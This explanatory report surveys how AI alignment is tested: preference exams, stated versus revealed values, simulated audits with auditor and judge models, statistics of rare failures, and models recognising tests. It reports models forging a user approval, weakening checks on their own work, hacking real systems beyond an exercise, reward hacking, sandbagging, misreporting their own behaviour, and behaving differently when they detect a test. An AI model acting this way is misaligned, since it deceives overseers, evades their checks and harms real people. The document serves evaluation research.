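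A pilot study with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy. Since the researchers aimed for an even mix of aligned and misaligned drivers, guessing would have scored about 50%. They supplied the preferences themselves and counted a driver as aligned if the journey it would choose looked reasonable. They call this way of judging drivers "unjustified" because it ignores states that a sensible driver rarely reaches. The 72% was also the best result from the many values of ε tested. Raising ε removed questions that aligned drivers were failing, but raising it too far let too many misaligned drivers pass.

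The exam can mark a harmless answer wrong, because people's answers often compare two bad journeys. A driver who would never choose either journey does no harm by ranking them differently from the person. When the researchers used a program to generate many extra questions, the exam became so strict that almost no driver passed.

### Two questions for every environment

Brown and colleagues also prove that a two-question exam can cover every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the available actions and their results differ. The tester scales the person's rewards so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, then builds two artificial environments. In any state except the best and worst, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. After the gamble, the robot remains where it lands.

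Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the person and the tester allows an error of 0.05. In the first environment α is 0.55, so the person wants the robot to stay. In the second it is 0.65, so the person wants it to gamble. A robot that does both must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own scale. If the same holds for every state, the robot's rewards are close enough to the person's to guarantee alignment within ε.

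The permitted error is ε(1 − γ)/2. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.05 limits the loss to 1 out of a best possible total of 10. If γ varies between environments, the tester has to use the largest γ to calculate the permitted error.

Each of the two "questions" covers what the robot would do in every state, so a world with a million states requires about two million choices. The tester also has to know the person's reward for each state and be able to build any environment, including gambles between the best and worst possible outcomes. Few hospitals could offer a robot a gamble in which a patient is either cured or dies, though they might simulate one.

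The proof also has a gap. It divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, which is zero for a robot that is indifferent between all states. Such a robot could give the right answers by chance.

### Do language models choose rationally?

None of these experiments involved a language model, though the exam would be easy to give to one, since it can answer every question in the table in ordinary words. Whether a pass would mean anything depends on the model meeting the proofs' assumptions: that it is rational, shares the person's features, and answers honestly and consistently.

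Some evidence supports the first assumption. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes on topics such as animals and public policy, then fitted one ranking per model and topic. These rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. But the paper's subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap", so a model may not act on a consistent ranking.

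Models' choices also look less consistent when the comparisons are more varied. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from worst to best. One series runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness someone has ever felt. Models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time.

*Incoherent Values?* then compared all seven versions with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator. A coherent model should choose happiness over the alligator at least as often when the happiness is more intense. On average, only 59.5% of the series followed this pattern without a drop. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Some drops may be due to chance, since the alligator example used only 20 trials per version. But if a model really prefers A to B, and B to an improved version of A, no set of weights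 describes its choices, so there are no weights to multiply by Δ.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) comes closest to testing Brown and colleagues' setting on language models. Models chose, for example, between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Weights fitted to a model's choices predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems. If each answer independently matched the weights 80.4% of the time, a model with exactly the right weights would answer all six questions of the driving exam correctly only 27% of the time. An exam that avoids close comparisons should pass more of these models, but requiring a perfect score would still fail many aligned ones.

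They also asked each model which attribute had mattered most. In 61.0% of cases, its answer matched the most important attribute according to the fitted weights. The two differed in 42.0% of cases when the top two attributes were nearly tied and in 11.0% when one clearly dominated. In 314 cases of disagreement, the researchers removed each attribute from the problem to see whether the choice changed. It changed 59.2% of the time when they removed the attribute identified by the weights, compared with 36.0% for the one the model had named. Asking a language model for its weights is therefore quick but unreliable, and a tester does better to infer them from its choices.

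### Features that the tester left out

The matrix contains only the features that the tester thought of. Suppose a hospital's features count the identifiers in an agent's answers but not the records it opens. Two courses of action that differ only in whether the agent opens a patient's file unnecessarily then have identical feature counts, so their row is all zeros. No question built from these features can distinguish an agent that opens such files from one that doesn't, and the test would miss the silent access that Lee and colleagues measured.

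The same word sometimes refers to different features for the tester and the model. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,000 written dilemmas and ranked 16 values by how often the models chose actions that served each value. Across ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average when the action affected a human than when it affected another AI system. A tester who treated privacy as one feature would average over this difference and predict the models' choices badly in both kinds of case.

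Brown and colleagues consider their biggest assumption to be that the person and the robot share the same features. They argue that features can be arbitrarily complex, and that newer robots can detect when their features fail to explain a person's instructions and ask about what is missing. This helps only if the instructions reveal the missing feature.

### What models say about themselves

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, and several studies have found that the two often differ.

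Chiu and colleagues directly asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value mattered more in each pair of 16 values. Both models ranked privacy 14th, yet it came first in their choices in the dilemmas. The stated rankings and those revealed by the dilemmas had a correlation of −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. An auditor who only asked the models about privacy might have failed both for neglecting it. However, the dilemmas were also written questions, so the models might choose differently when handling real records.

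Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared self-descriptions with measured behaviour for 12 model set-ups on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The model had to predict this rate for each school subject, and the researchers calculated how well the predictions tracked the measured rates. They then tried the same with other sources of prediction:

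| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, choosing between two situations | 0.22 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
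| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Models' predictions therefore seem to contain some information about how AI systems behave, but very little about how each model differs from the others. When models predicted rates of harmful behaviour from a description, their predictions were also 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar cannot fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting, but either would make a test that relies on a model's answers untrustworthy.

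Similar problems affect habits that a model has little reason to hide. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, observed agents doing 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. They recorded 23 kinds of behaviour, including whether the agent states its assumptions and how it handles conflicting requirements from a user. They then asked 14 of the models to pick their own typical behaviour from a list. The answers matched the most common observed behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, at 34.8%, was barely above chance. A language model labelled the observed behaviour and agreed with human labels about 84% of the time, so some mismatches may be labelling errors.

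*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which covers 4,941 scenarios, reports that models wrote dialogue that conflicted with their stated values even after reasoning explicitly. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the mismatch varied with the value, the culture and the topic, so a tester cannot apply one standard correction.

Studies of games have found similar results. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict their choices in the final round of a game, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, which matters when testing for selfishness. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the amount of responsibility agents claimed for a joint decision had little to do with how far they had compromised.

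### How the wording changes the answer

Part of the mismatch comes from which answers the questions allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed rankings of values in 24 models. When models had to name one value as more important, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. Forcing a choice had apparently mixed the model's firm preferences with near-random ones.

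Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well instead lowered the correlation to around zero or below, because many models then made so few definite choices. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the measured gap depends heavily on the method, so a low correlation does not prove that a model acts against its stated values. The result is still a problem for an exam built from forced choices, since a model may give a definite answer without having any preference.

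Choices in concrete situations seem to be more stable than statements about values. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Chiu and colleagues found an agreement of 0.762 between rankings from different kinds of dilemma, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.550 across five wordings of a direct question about values. Concrete choices still vary. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem, either unchanged or with its options or attributes in a different order, pairs of answers agreed 73.3% of the time.

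### Building the exam from tasks

These findings are a reason to use an exam that records what an agent does rather than one that asks about its values. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (2026) ranked models' values based on those expressed in their answers to chat questions. The rankings only sometimes predicted behaviour in situations unrelated to safety.

Even a few tasks can reveal some tendencies that carry over to other tasks. When Song and colleagues profiled an agent on about nine of their 86 tasks, the closest match among the profiles from the remaining tasks was the same model's 80% of the time. With half the tasks, the figure was 90%. However, recognising a model by its habits is easier than predicting whether it will respect a value.

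The choice of tasks still matters, because a scenario that sounds like the right test may measure something else. When Blandfort and Pawar had a program write new scenarios from descriptions of their evaluations, models' behaviour in the new scenarios correlated at only 0.14 with their behaviour in the originals.

A hospital could use Brown and colleagues' method for choosing questions without relying on their proofs. For each pair of actions that its privacy rule distinguishes, such as opening a whole record or only the lab results, it could set a task that forces the agent to choose, then read the log. It would need to repeat each task many times, vary the wording and disguise the test, since some models behave differently when they detect one. This would estimate how often the agent makes the wrong choice, but would not give the guarantee that Δ provides for a rational robot.

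## Running whole systems through simulated situations

A hospital can give its records agent several hundred invented requests and count how often it opens files unnecessarily. This method uses many more test cases than Brown and colleagues' exam, which relies on a few well-chosen questions. It also tests the model together with its tools and the surrounding software, so it can reveal faults that arise only when the parts work together.

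The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the situations that matter, such as requests from ward clerks, in the proportions that last year's logs show.
2. Generate individual cases by filling in patients, illnesses and wording.
3. Run the system on each case, in a copy of the hospital's software that contains only invented records.
4. Score each run by a fixed criterion, such as whether the agent opened a file that the task did not need.
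5. Divide the number of failures by the number of runs to estimate the failure rate, and work out the margin of error.

Twelve failures in 400 runs give an estimate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 5%.

### What a clean record proves

If the agent never fails, the estimate is zero, but the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, the tester looks for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

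(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 1% limit for 300 clean runs and a limit of 0.1% for 3,000. One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The rule shows why road testing alone cannot establish that a self-driving car is safe. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher, a developer needs 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the car's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human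 rate means 8.8 billion miles. Strictly, the developer has to restart the count after every software change.

Simulated miles are much cheaper, but the rule assumes independent runs. A hospital that runs 30 cases ten times each has 300 results but may have learned about only 30 situations. In the worst case, its upper limit is therefore 3/30, or 10%, rather than 3/300, or 1%. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran scenarios for language models five times each. Scores varied little between runs when a scenario nearly always or nearly never drew out the behaviour being tested, and varied much only for the scenarios in between.

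The limit also applies only to situations like the ones in the sample. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to check real coding-agent sessions for behaviours including "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission. Severe cases appeared in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public collection, but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. If that 0.0% means no cases at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.08% for the Transluce sessions. The rate in the public sessions was more than 20 times that limit.

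### Searching for rare failures

Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 100,000, and a self-driving car hits the child in 10% of those cases. The car then hits a child about once in a million trips. A simulator that copied ordinary traffic would have to run about 50 million trips to produce 50 such collisions.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous event common, then corrects for having done so. The tester puts a running child in half of 1,000 simulated trips and observes, say, 50 collisions. Children now appear 50,000 times as often as on real roads, so each collision counts as only 1/50,000 of one. The estimated rate is

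(50 × 1/50,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million

The margin of error is about 27% either way, which is good for so few trips. But the estimate assumes that a child runs out on one trip in 100,000. If children run out five times as often, the true collision rate is five times as high. The tester also learns little about other dangers. Even if all 500 trips without a child go well, the rule of three implies that the car could still fail on up to 0.6% of such trips, which is 6,000 times the estimated collision rate.

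An adversarial search adjusts the situation to make the system fail. The tester lets a program vary how far ahead the child appears and how fast the child runs. On the first run the car stops three metres short. The program keeps whichever changes shrink that gap, and on the 40th run the car hits the child. The collision proves that the simulated car can fail, and engineers can replay it to find the cause. The collision rate of 2.5% across the 40 runs doesn't estimate how often the car would fail on real roads, because the program steered the runs toward a collision. That combination of distance and speed might occur on one real trip in a billion. Even if the search had found no collision, a better search might have found one.

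### Forecasting from a small sample

Some failures are too rare to observe directly but develop in stages that testers can measure one at a time. Developers often release a language model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a case from use inside the company. A check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model passed it with a quote the user never wrote. Monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs.

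If a failure occurs in one session in 10,000, a tester who runs 4,000 ordinary sessions has about a two-thirds chance of never seeing it. Suppose an agent reaches an approval check in one session in 100. The tester can save many sessions at that point and restart the agent from these saved points 500 times in total. If the agent forges the approval in 10 of the restarts, the forecast rate of forged approvals is 1/100 × 1/50, or one session in 5,000.

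Starting a test from a saved session works only if the session resembles one the agent would reach on its own. This is a problem for new models, because the saved sessions often come from an older model. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly as starting points for tests, partly because one model's transcripts are unlike those another would produce.

Another method extrapolates from the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next fragment of text as it writes. A tester with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular forbidden answer without waiting for it to appear. Suppose the tester does this for 10,000 questions from patients. In a random 100 of them, the question most likely to produce the answer has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. In a random 1,000, the highest chance is one in 100,000, and in all 10,000 it is one in 10,000. If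 the pattern continues, the highest chance among a million questions will be 1%.

The pattern must eventually break because no probability exceeds 1, and it may break much sooner. A model that misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase would look normal on all 10,000 questions. The method also suits short, fixed answers better than long sessions, in which an agent can violate someone's privacy in too many ways to list. Anthropic considers some behaviours too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of tests, and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

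### Using language models as testers

Simulating a conversation means writing the user's messages, the contents of files and the result of every tool call. Current testing software gives most of this work to other language models. An auditor model plays the user and makes up the tool results for the target, which is the model under test. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a tool for exploring a model's behaviour broadly. People write short descriptions of situations, such as the target coming across private information that could clear someone of blame, and the auditor fills in the details. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the first is unproductive. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 descriptions and two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts for each target. Three judges scored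 every transcript.

In the tool's third version, Anthropic separated the auditor from the target so that users can change one without the other. Anthropic also handed the tool to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, to keep it independent of any AI developer. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software people actually use. According to Meridian Labs, the target then receives its real instructions and tools, and the auditor types messages as a person would.

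Bloom measures one chosen behaviour. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and writes a fuller account of it.
2. It invents scenarios that might draw the behaviour out.
3. An auditor plays each scenario with the target, and stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

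Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including flattering a user's delusions, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. They counted a score of 7 or more as a case of the behaviour. The tool's current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's framework and comes with 20 ready-made behaviours. Its judge also scores how realistic each scenario was.

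Petri therefore resembles an adversarial search, and its transcripts are most useful as examples of what can go wrong. Bloom measures how often a behaviour occurs, but in scenarios that a model invented to provoke it. If the model being tested flatters delusions in 30% of Bloom's conversations, the rate in conversations with real users could be far lower.

Gupta and colleagues had no true rates to compare with, so they tested Bloom on models they had secretly instructed to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from ordinary models. The exception was a model told to promote itself, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

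The choice of auditor can change the result considerably. For one odd trait, "increasing pep", scores for the instructed and ordinary models differed by about six points with the best auditor and about one with GPT-5. A researcher using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely present.

### How far to trust the judge

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly lie between about 0.74 and 0.93.

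A rank correlation also measures only whether the judge puts transcripts in the same order as people. A judge that scored everything two points lower than people would have a perfect correlation, but a transcript that people scored 8 would get a 6 and no longer count. The researchers therefore checked high and low scores separately, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on those scores. Repeating the judgement doesn't reveal this kind of error, because a judge can give the same wrong score each time. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score when it reread a transcript, but that score could still be wrong.

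In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested judges on transcripts that people had already labelled for the research group METR. They allowed each judge to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts that showed no misbehaviour. At that setting, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

Even with those figures, most flags can be wrong when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. If the judge flags 80 of those and 495 of the others, only about 14% of its flags are correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that judges like these are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

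The estimate needs a correction for the judge's errors. In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of transcripts. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between 80% and 5% gives the true rate of 1%. A tester who believed the false-alarm rate was 4% would get 2.3% instead. Testers therefore need to know the judge's false-alarm rate very precisely when the behaviour is rare, and 40 hand-scored transcripts are far too few to measure it that precisely.

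AI judges can also be too sympathetic to the agents they assess. After agents from OpenAI broke into the company Hugging Face, METR used AI to read more than a thousand transcripts. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

Some failures occur in transcripts that no judge reviews. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had reached the open internet. The search found three break-ins to outside systems but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, which staff discovered while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found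 the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

### What a recent audit found

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 audit sessions for each model, based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises an earlier version of the audit, which had 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios. The auditor can now give the target a real, isolated computer. A judge scores each session on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and warmth.

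In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on this audit. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5. It cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests and more readily believed users who claimed to have permission. It was also slightly more willing to get around a required approval, which matches what the company's monitoring found in ordinary use. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task.

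Mythos 5 was both an auditor and the judge for these sessions. If Mythos 5 and its successor share a blind spot, neither the scenarios nor the scores would reveal it. Anthropic also acknowledges that most sessions are in English, few are very long, and other AI agents appear only as roles the auditor plays. It also says the audit has too few impossible tasks, a kind of task that sometimes leads models to look for weaknesses in the restrictions placed on them.

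In a separate test, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without giving them a password. Every model tried to obtain credentials in every run, for instance by guessing common passwords. A set of scenarios without a locked screen would not have revealed this behavior.

### The gap between simulation and reality

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This implies a failure rate between about 11% and 35%, but the estimate applies only to exercises like this one, with the model's usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

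In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the situation as a true simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend keeping runs in which the model calls its victims simulated and counting them as important evidence. The original incident supports this, because the model's victims in that case were real.

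A more common worry is that the simulation is too crude. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real use. The transcripts' score for how hard they were to distinguish from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which suggests that the cruder audits had measured this behaviour reasonably well. Other behaviours may be more sensitive to realism, especially if a model acts differently when it detects a test. By Anthropic's own scoring, awareness of being tested shaped choices in 43% of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2 (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

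Making a scenario more realistic can also lower the failure rate by making the opportunity to misbehave harder to notice. After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, this was probably because some models missed the temptations, which now came later and among more mundane material. A tester who sees misbehaviour fall after such a change should check how many target models noticed the opportunity, and calculate the misbehaviour rate among those.

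### When the target is a value

An assistant's measured failure rate depends on which scenarios the testers write. Someone testing a car can count how often children run into roads, but nobody has counted how often an assistant could betray a confidence, and there is no agreed list of those situations. Suppose an agent reveals a patient's diagnosis whenever a worried relative asks, and never otherwise. It fails 1% of the time if a worried relative asks in 20 of 2,000 scenarios, and 10% if one asks in 200. For this reason, Anthropic treats its audit scores mainly as a way to compare models.

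Even comparisons between models can depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose model A gives in to 10% of relatives and 2% of employers, while model B gives in to 4% of relatives and 6% of employers. If 80% of the scenarios involve relatives and the rest involve employers, A fails 8.4% of the time and B 4.4%. If 80% involve employers, A fails 3.6% of the time and B 5.6%, so the ranking reverses. A hospital can check for this problem by having nurses and patients write separate sets of scenarios. If the two sets rank the models differently, the hospital should report the results for each kind of situation separately.

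Scoring is harder too, because a breach of privacy is often less obvious than a collision. An agent that tells a man's sister which ward he is in might be helping a frightened family or exposing him to someone he fears. Zhang's judge could mark a case as a "tough call", so readers can see how much of a result depends on debatable cases.

The measured failure rate can vary greatly with what counts as a failure. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recorded cheating that earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes on one large group of programming tasks. On a group of tasks shared by recent models, it flagged attempts to obtain answers from outside the task in roughly 20% of episodes. The two groups differ, but most of the gap probably comes from what Anthropic counted. Anthropic adds that whether an attempt is bad often depends heavily on context. A tester can check how much the definition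 matters by scoring the same transcripts under a strict and a lenient reading of the value. If the verdict changes, more runs will not settle the disagreement, because it is about how to interpret the value.

Some violations can be detected only by pooling the results of many runs. Suppose an agent offers an early appointment to 60% of men and 50% of women with the same symptoms. Each transcript looks reasonable, so a judge that reads them one by one would pass them all. The tester needs about 400 simulated patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

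Other harms take months to develop. Patients may stop mentioning embarrassing symptoms once they learn how many people can read the agent's notes, or doctors may gradually stop checking its summaries. The agent will get a clean score on an hour-long test both before and after this happens. Testers can see the problem only when the score stays the same while something gets worse outside the simulation, such as complaints rising or doctors missing more errors. A tester can tell the auditor to play a patient who has used the agent for six months, but the auditor can only guess how such a patient would have changed.

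Simulated people may also react differently from real ones on the first day. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run a campaign to manipulate opinion. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of danger, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model's targets were simulated. The same doubt applies to reassuring results. A simulated patient may notice at once that an agent has withheld something and politely ask for it, while many real patients would never know to ask.

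A failure rate that changes when a different model plays the users, as it did with GPT-5 in Bloom, is a warning sign. Similar rates across several such models are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because the models may all have learned the same idea of how a patient talks. The hospital can test this by asking 50 volunteers to go through some of the same scenarios with invented records. If the agent withholds information from 5% of the simulated patients and 20% of the volunteers, the simulation underestimates the failure rate, even though thousands of runs make its figure precise.

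## When a system behaves differently because it is being tested

A hospital that tests its records agent on invented patients assumes that the agent will handle real patients' records the same way. The assumption fails if the agent's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Even simple software can behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to use their full emissions controls only when the software detected a laboratory test. Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed the difference. Researchers first noticed it when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads.

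### Two agents with the same test results

Suppose the record number of every invented patient begins with "TEST". Agent A never opens a file unnecessarily. Agent B behaves exactly like agent A when the record number begins with "TEST", but opens files unnecessarily in 10% of other tasks. Any rule for judging the test logs will treat the two agents the same.

More runs of the same test do not help the hospital tell agent A from agent B. If it starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it has agent B, it should still think so after three million clean runs, because both agents were equally likely to produce them. More runs are useful when failures are random. Suppose the alternative to agent A is agent C, which opens a file unnecessarily in 1% of tasks of every kind. Agent C would get through 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs would lower the hospital's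 estimate of the chance that it has agent C from 10% to about 0.5%.

Thirty tasks with ordinary record numbers would have a 96% chance of exposing agent B. But the hospital would have to think of changing the record numbers, and another agent could tell tests from real work by a sign that nobody has noticed.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. Suppose that, for every prior interaction and sign of testing that can occur in the test, two systems have the same probability of taking any given action. Multiplying these probabilities along an interaction gives the same result for both systems, so both are equally likely to produce any given set of test results. No rule based on those results can therefore tell the systems apart better than chance.

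He also simulated robots crossing a grid with lava. In every test layout, visible guardrails surrounded the safe bridge, but in later use the guardrails appeared only half the time. One robot always avoided the lava, while another took a shortcut through the lava when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first robot failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In later use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%, so the second must have failed on nearly every run without guardrails.

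### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The possible systems include some whose behaviour can depend on signs of testing.
- At least two possible systems behave identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere.

The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem doesn't apply if a tester can rule out agents like B, for instance by reading a program's rules. It also gives no estimate of how likely such agents are. Like Agarwal's argument about finite tests, it limits what a tester can prove from behaviour alone.

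Santos-Grueiro also shows that a system's behaviour can differ only slightly between tests and real use if its surroundings reveal little about whether it is being tested. For a simpler version of his limit, suppose half of all cases are tests, and the best possible guess about whether a case is a test, based on everything the agent can see, is right 55% of the time. The rate of any behaviour can then differ between tests and real use by at most 10 percentage points. If it differed by more, someone could guess right more than 55% of the time by watching the behaviour. If the best guess is right 90% of the time, the limit is 80 points, which offers little reassurance.

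### A model trained to respond to a label

To show that a language model can behave like agent B, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. The model had to output the label "REFUSE" when an opening message announced an evaluation and "COMPLY" when it announced real use. On new requests with the same two messages, the model chose the right label every time.

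He then reworded the messages without changing their meaning. Across 2,880 cases, the model gave the right label only 15.9% of the time:

| Meaning of the reworded message | REFUSE | COMPLY | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is in a test | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| The model is in real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model refused about as often under both meanings, so it had learned to respond to particular words rather than to the idea of a test. Santos-Grueiro interprets the fall from 100% to 15.9% as uncertainty about which policy the model is following, but the model gave neither label in two-thirds of cases. Even so, a tester who relied on reworded messages would have seen the "COMPLY" behaviour only once.

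This experiment shows that a developer can deliberately train such a model with ordinary methods, but not that the same thing happens by accident. Deckenbach and colleagues, whom Großmann cites, provide some evidence that it does. They found that models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. A model could therefore pick up test-dependent behaviour from its training text without any developer intending it.

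### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%.

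Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. The study predates several models now in use, which may score higher. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores, because every model tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more real than those written by GPT or Gemini.

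Asking a model directly whether it is being tested measures its ability to recognise tests, but it may notice fewer of them unprompted. Researchers estimate how often models notice unprompted by searching their written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such remarks in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition for 11 of 15 models. Using tests that involve harmful requests, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 12.6% to 51.8% of answers, depending on the model and test. The rate therefore depends heavily on the test, and safety tests may be especially easy to spot.

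These counts can miss cases where a model recognises the test but does not write this down, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognise the test.

Feng and colleagues also compared OLMo 3 after three stages of training, using the intermediate versions that its developer publishes. Remarks about tests were about equally common after the first two stages but much more common after the last, which rewards answers that a program can check. Training a model to reason better may thus also make it more likely to recognize tests.

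### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's remarks about being in a test have little effect on its behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

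Comparing runs in which an agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't does not establish whether recognising the test changes its behaviour. Suppose the agent opens files unnecessarily in 2% of the runs in which it mentions a test and 10% of the rest. Recognising the test might have made it more careful, but crude scenarios may also be both easier to recognise and less tempting, which would produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary whether the agent recognises the test while keeping the scenario fixed.

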